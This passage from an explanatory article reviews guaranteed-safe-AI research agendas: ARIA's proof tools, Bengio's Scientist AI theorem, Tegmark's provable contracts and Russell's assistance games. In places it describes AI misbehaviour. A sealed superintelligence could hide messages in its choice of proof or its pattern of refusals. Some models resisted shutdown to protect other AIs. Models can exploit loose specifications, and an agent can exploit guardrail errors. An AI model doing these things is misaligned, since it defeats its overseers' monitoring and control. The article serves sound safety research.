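The theory teams are meant to produce a single definition of the new languages, which Dalrymple expected to run to hundreds of pages and appear in September 2026. That month's version of ARIA's *Funded projects* still listed it as an intended output. He expected useful tools by the end of 2027, but said in the summer of 2026 that there was nothing yet to try out on a physical system.

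### A proof database for AI agents

Most proof software is designed for a person typing text into files. Ammann wants a system that lets thousands of AI agents work on the same proof, which may be orders of magnitude larger than any existing proof. It would store programs, specifications and proofs as structured objects that agents can search and take apart. Each agent would work on its own copy, and the system would merge the copies later. If two changes conflicted, it would identify the rule they broke, whereas ordinary version-control software only shows which lines of text differ. It would accept a theorem only with a valid proof, so later users could rely on its theorems as much as they trust the checker and its axioms.

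An early version of such a system, called Kolm, is on GitHub. Dalrymple described it to The Cognitive Revolution as more of a database than a proof assistant. It checks proofs piece by piece while many contributors are still building them. The plan is for Kolm to accept results already checked in Lean, and for Lean users to be able to use Kolm within their own proofs. Dalrymple wanted a design for "a million geniuses in a data center", because he expects more from large numbers of cooperating AIs than from a single enormously intelligent one.

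### What people still have to check

Even when AI can produce proofs quickly, people still have to check what the proofs assume. In the warehouse example, an AI could produce the certificate in a second, and a checker would accept it even faster. Neither would detect the error if the true probability of a delivery were 1/2, in which case the stock would be certain to run out eventually. They also wouldn't detect that the hospital needs the medicine to be in date. Ammann therefore writes that trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions".

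Software has the same problem. In November 2025, Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a verified firewall for the internet connections between parts of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. If its specification required only that no message from an unauthorised sender get through, a firewall that blocked every message would meet it. Somebody has to realise that the specification must also define which messages to let through.

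He also hoped that AI companies would train models on the programme's tools, because a proof must cover every case, which makes it much harder to cheat on than a set of tests. But rewarding a model for satisfying careless specifications encourages it to exploit their gaps, much as rewarding it for passing careless tests does.

Ammann is therefore funding interfaces that show people edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions, and that help experts put their unwritten knowledge into words. Social science teams study how the people who bear a risk should help set its limit. They will also study how a regulator could know that a proof applies to the system actually in use, and how a company could prove something about its product without revealing trade secrets. Safety regulators have long faced these questions, but they matter more when trust in a system depends mostly on its specification.

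### Verified security components

The best precedent comes from cybersecurity. Kathleen Fisher, ARIA's chief executive since February 2026, previously led HACMS, an American military research programme on verified software. Its verified components, among them a small operating-system kernel called seL4, ran on real machines, including a crewed helicopter, and withstood sustained attacks by testers. However, larger systems took so much more work to verify that few others could use the method. ARIA wants to know whether AI has changed this.

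In 2026 ARIA invited "Blue Teams" to build security-critical components with machine-checked proofs of their most important properties, under stated assumptions about what an attacker can do. The teams work in eight-week sprints so they can adjust their ambitions as AI improves. Innovate UK Business Connect's funding notice, *ARIA*, put the award at £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team. An independent "Red Team", funded with £2 million to £3 million, tries to break what they build. It can use attacks outside the stated assumptions, which the proofs do not cover.

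The call closed on 1 July, and by mid-October ARIA had announced eight projects worth £22 million. Their targets range from containers for AI agents to code that runs on millions of Android devices. It is too soon to judge the results, because even a team that started the day the call closed could have completed only two sprints by early December.

SAILS, one of the earlier teams working on physical systems, has studied how medicines reach patients. The team, led by two executives of the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people in the biopharmaceutical supply chain, built mathematical models of their processes and identified the most promising uses for the programme's methods. It is now working with industrial partners, but has not yet shown a supply chain running under a quantitative guarantee.

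### Where Dalrymple stands now

Dalrymple still believes the original method is technically feasible. In 2022 he thought it would take five to ten years, while the AI researcher Connor Leahy expected 30 to 60. Dalrymple now says that even five to ten years was too long, because the method would have to be ready today to keep dangerous superintelligence from being deployed.

He thinks the political half of the plan is no longer viable. His main reason is a Chinese project, which Reuters reported at the end of 2025, to stop depending on the Dutch company ASML for the machines that make advanced chips. He argues that, whether or not the project works, China's leaders have enough reason to believe in it that a joint slowdown no longer makes sense for them. He also thinks companies and governments would stop if they all believed there was at least a 50% chance of catastrophe, but that the perceived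 risk has been falling since about 2024. He accepts that a serious warning could reverse this decline. He thinks the United States and China could still agree to reserve the most capable models for vetted organisations, because both could keep racing.

If the world did pause, he would keep superintelligence in a sealed environment and, as Ammann also suggests, accept an answer only if it was provably the only correct one. A request for a protective mask, for example, would specify the cost, weight and efficiency, then perhaps fifty tiebreakers, such as the smoothest shape and the most even curvature. Only one design would be best, so the AI could not hide a message in it.

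The operators would need further precautions. One theorem can have many proofs, so the AI could hide a message in its choice of proof unless a machine checked the proof and then discarded it. The AI could also choose whether to answer each problem, and over thousands of problems it could encode a message in the pattern of refusals.

Dalrymple estimated that such tasks generate 5 to 12% of GDP but gave no calculation, so the range is best read as an expert's guess. Many of these tasks involve critical infrastructure, where reliability is worth more than the share of GDP suggests.

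He has meanwhile become much less afraid of AI. In January 2026 he cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if nobody made further progress on alignment, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*. By the summer he put the chance of doom below 5%. He expects some AI systems to go rogue, but many more to be aligned and to form a coalition that keeps the rogue ones from causing a catastrophe. He says they can do this only if they can prove things to each other, so he now sees AIs as the main users of the programme's tools.

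Dalrymple gives the example of twenty AIs working together, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of defecting on any day. If they fail independently, a majority will essentially never defect at once. But if they share a flaw that makes them all defect together, the chance stays at one in a thousand a day, or about 31% over a year. He thinks that giving the AIs different instructions is probably enough to prevent this, and that using models from different companies would help further. The programme's tools cannot show whether he is right, because they can prove that software meets its specification but not that the AI that wrote it has good intentions.

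Dalrymple's confidence that most AIs will be good rests partly on an experiment in which training a model to write insecure code also made it praise Hitler. He infers that models represent good and evil along a single direction, so that training in one virtue strengthens the others. He adds that misaligned products sell badly. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, told Transformer that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because models are not yet really superhuman. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expects much of what works now to stop working once models are superhuman.

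Dalrymple's optimism also rests on moral realism, the view that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks. He regards wisdom as the ability to perceive such facts, and he has questioned each new generation of language models to see whether they were acquiring it. He says they began to do so in 2025. He calls this evidence "so empirical, as opposed to rigorous, that I can't even transfer the evidence", and urges people to try the experiment themselves.

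Gabriel Alfour, a co-founder of the AI company Conjecture, disagreed sharply with Dalrymple in a published dialogue in January 2026. In the introduction to Dalrymple's summer interview, Anthropic's model Fable 5 wrote that a model that had merely learned to imitate what people find wise would give the same answers. Repeating the experiment would not rule out this possibility.

Ammann's programme requires much less to be true. She assumes that AI agents can do a large share of the proving without anyone trusting them blindly, and she lists whether frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030 as an open question.

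## What the other authors propose and where they stand now

Ammann's programme checks what frontier models produce, while Bengio wants to train a different kind of model. Bengio, scientific director of LawZero, a non-profit in Montréal, thinks present training methods give models goals that nobody chose. Models first learn to imitate people, who want to survive and to protect one another, and developers then reward the answers that people like. Bengio told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with a podcast, that some models had disobeyed instructions to save other AIs from shutdown. He suspects the models learned this by imitation, because it earns them no obvious reward.

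His alternative, the Scientist AI, estimates how likely a statement is to be true. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) divide agency into the means to act, preferences about outcomes, and intelligence. They want to limit the first two and keep the third, so that the system predicts harm or benefit without having a preference for either, as a weather model predicts rain.

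### How the Scientist AI learns

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) set out the formal argument in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. The predictor is a neural network that learns to approximate a Bayesian posterior, because no computer could calculate one exactly. The exact calculation would assign a probability to every possible explanation of the world, favouring short explanations, and then update those probabilities by Bayes' rule on a fixed set of data.

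The raw text is the same as for today's models, but every record carries a label. Most records are labelled "communication acts", meaning only that a given source said something at a given time. Direct measurements, the outputs of programs and proved theorems are labelled as facts. Suppose the members of a flat-Earth society would post the same messages whether the Earth was flat or round. Their posts are then equally probable under both hypotheses, so by Bayes' rule a million of them leave the odds unchanged. An ordinary language model trained on the same posts would become more likely to repeat them.

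Whenever somebody is recorded as claiming X, the system must consider "X is true" as a possible cause. A second component, the Explainer, proposes such causes, and the predictor assigns them probabilities. This trains the predictor to judge claims that nobody has checked. A user can then ask whether X is true, not just what a person would say about X.

The case for accuracy has four steps. The labels give the predictor something definite to learn, and the hidden causes favour explanation over imitation. With enough computation, the predictor approaches the posterior, and confident mistakes become rare. One version of the last step defines a confident mistake as giving a probability of more than 95% to a statement that deserves less than 90%, or less than 5% to one that deserves more than 10%.

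The proof of the last step takes only a few lines, because any such mistake is a gap of more than five percentage points and the paper has already assumed that gaps of any fixed size become rare. The proof therefore depends almost entirely on that assumption. Bengio and colleagues also assume, as a premise to test, that factual wording keeps its intended meaning in fields such as psychology, where the data contain few verified facts. They list what the labelling process must achieve but do not supply a finished algorithm for it.

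### The safety theorem

An accurate predictor could still be dangerous if it learned to influence events. Suppose a published forecast can start a bank run. If the forecast is 20%, depositors stay fairly calm and the chance of a run is 20%. If the forecast is 99%, they panic and the chance is 99%. Both forecasts are accurate, but a predictor rewarded for how its forecasts turned out would learn to publish the second and cause the run, because confident forecasts that come true score better.

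Bengio and colleagues therefore forbid any training signal that depends on what a released prediction does to the world. Developers may not even use accuracy after release to choose between versions of the model. The predictor only estimates hypothetical probabilities, such as how likely a run would be if the forecast were 99%. Separate code, which people can audit, selects among the self-consistent forecasts and may pick the safer one. Fornasiere and colleagues say that getting accurate estimates of this kind remains an open problem.

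The predictor also serves as a guardrail. Before the system releases an answer, the predictor estimates how much releasing it would raise the log-odds of some harm, compared with withholding it. Log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)), so doubling a small probability adds about 0.7. If the increase reaches a threshold, the system withholds the answer. Small increases could still add up, since a thousand releases that each added 0.01 would multiply the odds of harm by about 22,000. The paper therefore has to assume separately that a guardrail using the exact posterior would keep the total within an acceptable limit.

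A predictor counts as dangerous if, even behind its own guardrail, it would exceed that limit. Training is partly random, and the theorem limits the chance that it produces a dangerous predictor. Sort all possible predictors into bands according to training loss, which measures their distance from the posterior. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band among randomly initialised networks, and let C be the most that training can multiply that share. Then, at every step of training,

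P(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

The proof is that the dangerous share within each band is at most C × R, so the average over all bands is too. If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a billion.

The whole difficulty is showing that C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes and that nothing in training encourages them. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to wrongly approve 100 critical messages to each of 100 users before the harm occurred. If 1% of predictors made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10^(−20,000).

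The paper calls that figure illustrative, and the theorem rightly does not assume independence, because a network's mistakes often have a common cause. If 1% of the predictors in a band had the same blind spot for slow manipulation, they could make all 10,000 mistakes together, and R would be at least 1%. The paper acknowledges in an appendix that the argument for a small R can fail if the harmful errors lie in directions that are common within a band.

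Bengio described the guarantee to 80,000 Hours as protection against anything that a randomly initialised network could not do. The theorem requires something stronger, because a random network is harmless through incompetence, while the bands that matter most contain highly capable predictors. Random initialisation almost never produces such predictors, so the share of dangerous ones among them is very hard to sample. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that neither C nor R can be computed directly in practice, and that searching for dangerous predictors could refute a small value of R but not certify one.

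They offer a fallback for readers who doubt that C is small. With unlimited training, the predictor approaches the posterior and becomes as safe as the posterior would be. This holds without any assumption about C, but a developer can't use it to determine when a real training run has gone far enough.

### What Bengio's guarantee leaves out

Bengio's guarantee applies to a training process, whereas the 2024 design verified a particular system or output. He also doesn't use a formal definition of harm, which he considers "essentially impossible" to write for anything involving people and society. Instead, designers describe the harm in ordinary language. If the description has several plausible meanings, the predictor should become less certain and the guardrail more likely to refuse. Such a description is only level 2 on the 2024 paper's scale. Using ordinary language avoids the hardest part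 of writing specifications, but no small trusted program can check how the network interprets the words.

The theorem also measures danger by the posterior's own probabilities. If the data contain too little evidence of a hazard, an honest predictor will underestimate it and still count as safe under the theorem. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper, calls the result a formal case resting on assumptions. The result does not cover deliberate misuse or one-off honest mistakes. The paper also does not fully solve the problem of hidden knowledge, since a network might hold beliefs that it never puts into words.

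Bengio and colleagues state that their guarantees do not rule out using the predictor as part of an agent. Someone could repeatedly ask it which action would most probably achieve a goal, and carry out each answer. The whole system would then be an agent, even though the predictor had no goals. Bengio wants to build a safe version of such an agent. He told 80,000 Hours that an agent trained separately might learn to find the guardrail's errors, so he would train both in one network and stop the agent from exploiting cases where the guardrail is unsure. He says similar mathematics will cover this agent, but the 2026 theorem does not.

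The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, asked what would happen if AI companies built dangerous agents before the Scientist AI was ready. Bengio replied that his programme should have something useful to offer whenever that happened. LawZero would first make a rough guardrail, perhaps by fine-tuning an existing model, which companies could add to their monitoring. He conceded that the mathematics probably would not apply to that version. It might still be an improvement, because a monitor trained differently from the agent is less likely to share its faults. But it would need testing to establish how well it worked, like any other monitor.

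He answered the objection that the whole approach may fail by saying that even a 1% chance of catastrophe is unacceptable and that he sees no better path. That is a good reason to fund the research, but it isn't evidence that the research will succeed. A full-scale agent would need about as much computing power as a leading commercial model, which LawZero cannot afford. He hopes that results from small models will persuade companies, governments or donors to pay for it.

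About eight months of mathematical work made Bengio more optimistic about avoiding loss of control. He now thinks it more likely that a small group will use AI to seize power. Unlike Dalrymple, who has given up on the political half of his plan, Bengio still wants countries to agree to develop advanced AI safely, share its benefits and not use it to dominate others.

### Tegmark and Omohundro: replacing the network with code

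Tegmark and Omohundro wanted much stronger guarantees than Bengio offers. In 2023 they argued that proof is the only path to safe and controllable artificial general intelligence (AGI). No intelligence, however great, can prove a false theorem or do what is provably impossible. But if no proof of safety exists, they thought, a hostile AI will very probably find a weakness.

If "guaranteed" means "proved", the conclusion is nearly true by definition. The argument explains why they want guarantees that hold whatever the AI intends, but it does not show that every unproved system has a weakness an AI could exploit in practice.

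They proposed a hierarchy of such guarantees. The lowest level is proof-carrying code, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis, in which a program comes with a proof that it meets its specification. Provably compliant hardware would run only such programs. "Provable contracts" would use secure hardware to check an action, such as a drone's take-off, before allowing it. "Meta-contracts" would govern how people create and change those contracts, for example by a vote, and at the highest level might encode basic human values.

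This resembles drug regulation, except that chips would enforce it automatically by rejecting unapproved software. It would work only if manufacturers everywhere adopted the standard and old chips no longer mattered. The specifications also become harder to define towards the top of the hierarchy, from a lock that opens only for the right key to a contract that encodes human values.

Tegmark and Omohundro expected AI to discover useful algorithms and rewrite them as ordinary code with proofs. They did not expect most of the deployed systems to be neural networks, because the workings of those networks looked too messy to verify. In *Provably Safe AI*, a November talk, Tegmark (2025) compared this approach to asking an expert to write a program for flying a rocket instead of putting the expert at the controls. He said that people can turn a modest part of their knowledge into code, while cats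 cannot write down what they know. He conjectures that the share grows with intelligence, so a superintelligent AI could turn much of what it knows into code.

Nobody has tested that conjecture at the level he has in mind. There is better evidence about how well AI can write verified code from a given specification. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, including Tegmark, collected 12,504 formal specifications and asked AI models to write programs and prove them correct. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language designed for verification, 44% in Verus, a verification system for Rust, and 27% in Lean. On the easier task of proving existing Dafny code correct, the success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in a year.

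Those scores date from September 2025, well before AI proved the theorems of late 2026, so they are weak evidence of the current limit. The tasks were also small and self-contained. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) notes that they do not fully capture real verified software, where a proof may depend on large libraries and long stretches of other code.

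Tegmark's Beneficial AI Foundation is now trying the method on Signal, the encrypted messaging app. One of its theorems is that, for a function that handles very large numbers in five 64-bit pieces, the output equals the input modulo a certain prime and each piece stays within its limits. In his April slides, *Open tools and standards for scaling software verification*, Tegmark (2026) has people write the specifications and lets coding agents write the proofs. At that time, the foundation was verifying individual functions and abstract communication protocols but had yet to connect the two. Its software lists every axiom and unfinished proof, so users can see what they are still taking on trust.

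Omohundro expected quick progress too. *Provably Safe AI*, his August 2024 post, which shares its title with Tegmark's talk, suggested that within two years AI might turn a specification for an industrial control system into verified code in an afternoon. The theorem-proving part of that forecast looks good. But in mid-2026 ARIA was still offering teams millions of pounds to verify security components over several weeks, so verified engineering was not yet routine. In *Regulating AGI*, Omohundro argues that AGI will make legal liability useless as a form of regulation, because an AI could hide where it came from and act strategically. He would regulate AGI through provable contracts instead. He still holds this broader ambition, though for DNA synthesis he defends only a list of permitted sequences.

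### Szegedy and Seshia: where specifications come from

People write the specifications for Signal by hand. Szegedy had already described the loop that the 2024 paper proposed in his 2020 research agenda. In this loop, a translator model and a prover model improve each other. Successful proofs would become training examples for both models, and the stronger prover could then check harder translations.

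Suppose the text says there are infinitely many primes. If the translator writes that every number is prime, the prover can refute the statement and the system discards it. But if the translator writes that there are infinitely many numbers, the proof succeeds even though the translation is wrong. Szegedy's guarantee therefore covers the formal theorem but assumes the translation is faithful. In 2025 he left xAI, his employer when the 2024 paper appeared, to work on verified mathematics and code at start-ups.

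Some tasks can't be described in a sentence that could be translated into a formal specification. Nobody can define in terms of pixels what makes an image show a pedestrian, which is why a self-driving car needs a neural network to recognise one. It is also hard to see how Tegmark could replace that network with verified code. Seshia keeps the network and writes a specification for the whole car, such as a requirement that the car never hit an obstacle in its lane.

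Engineers can then work out what the network has to achieve. Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second, reacts in half a second and brakes at 8 metres per second squared. It covers 10 metres before braking and 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres while braking. With a 5-metre margin, the network must detect an obstacle while it is still at least 40 metres away. A proof can show that the controller and brakes stop the car in time if the network meets this requirement.

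The guarantee applies to the whole car, but it depends on an assumption about the network. Seshia's group looks for violations by searching simulated scenes with different positions, colours and lighting. This is still testing, but it focuses on errors that could cause harm. Missing a distant parked car, for example, is harmless if the network detects it in time to stop.

### Russell and Skalse: learning what people want

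Russell doubts that people can write down everything they want, so he would build machines that are uncertain about what people want. He models this as an assistance game, in which a person and a machine receive the same reward, which depends on preferences that only the person knows. The machine starts with a range of possible preferences and learns from what the person does.

Suppose a machine is considering an action that is worth +10 to its user with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Acting at once has an expected value of 7 − 6 = 1, and switching itself off is worth 0. If it first lets the user decide whether to switch it off, the user will allow only the good action, and the expected value is 7. In general, with U as the action's value to the user,

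E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

The machine therefore has a reason to leave its off switch alone. That reason disappears if the machine is certain about the user's preferences, and weakens if the user often makes mistakes.

In this setting, "provably beneficial" means there is a proof that people should expect to be better off, by their own standards, with the machine than without it. The proof assumes that the machine solves the game well, that people's true preferences are among those it considers, and that it correctly models how their behaviour reflects those preferences. Somebody would still have to show that a trained neural network plays the game this way.

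Russell has recently argued in public about how safe society should require AI to be. Transformer reports that in December 2025 he said safe, aligned AI was possible but would not come without regulation. He said companies would need to make their systems "millions of times safer" to reduce the risk to the level people accept from nuclear reactors or asteroid strikes. Making a 10% risk a million times smaller would leave a risk of one in ten million. Bengio's theorem provides no measured values for such a calculation, and the proofs about assistance games do not cover present systems.

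Skalse's work shows how much a person's behaviour can leave unsettled about their preferences. Suppose a driver always stops at red lights. The driver may care about pedestrians or only about fines, and either motive would produce the same behaviour wherever there are cameras. A machine that learned the wrong motive would behave differently from the driver on a road without cameras. If engineers used the learned preference as a safety specification, a verifier could correctly prove that a dangerous car met it.

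Some of this ambiguity remains even with unlimited data from one environment. Adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to any reward R for moving from state s to state s′ leaves the best plan unchanged, where Φ is any bounded function of the state and γ, which is below 1, discounts future rewards. Over an endless sequence of moves, the added terms cancel except for −Φ at the starting state, so every plan from that state changes in value by the same amount. Behaviour therefore cannot show which reward was the true one.

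This change is harmless as long as the environment stays the same. Skalse and colleagues worked out which differences between rewards a learner can detect from various kinds of data, and when the differences it can't detect matter in a new environment. They also showed that a learner can infer the wrong preferences if it has the wrong model of how people make decisions. Russell thinks some lasting uncertainty is useful because it gives the machine a reason to keep consulting people. A verifier that relies on a learned specification should check against every preference that still fits the evidence.

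### The remaining authors

The other eight authors brought more specialised work. Alessandro Abate verifies control systems that involve chance. Clark Barrett builds automated logic solvers and has applied them to small neural networks. He is also listed among the collaborators on the Tegmark slides about Signal. Joseph Halpern developed formal accounts of causation and harm. Jeannette Wing had proposed extending formal methods to trustworthy AI, and Dalrymple and colleagues list her agenda among their central examples. Joshua Tenenbaum models human thought with probabilistic programs, and Tan Zhi-Xuan uses similar models to infer people's goals from their actions. Ding Zhao studies how to test self-driving cars for rare accidents, and Ben Goldhaber helped bring the separate agendas together.
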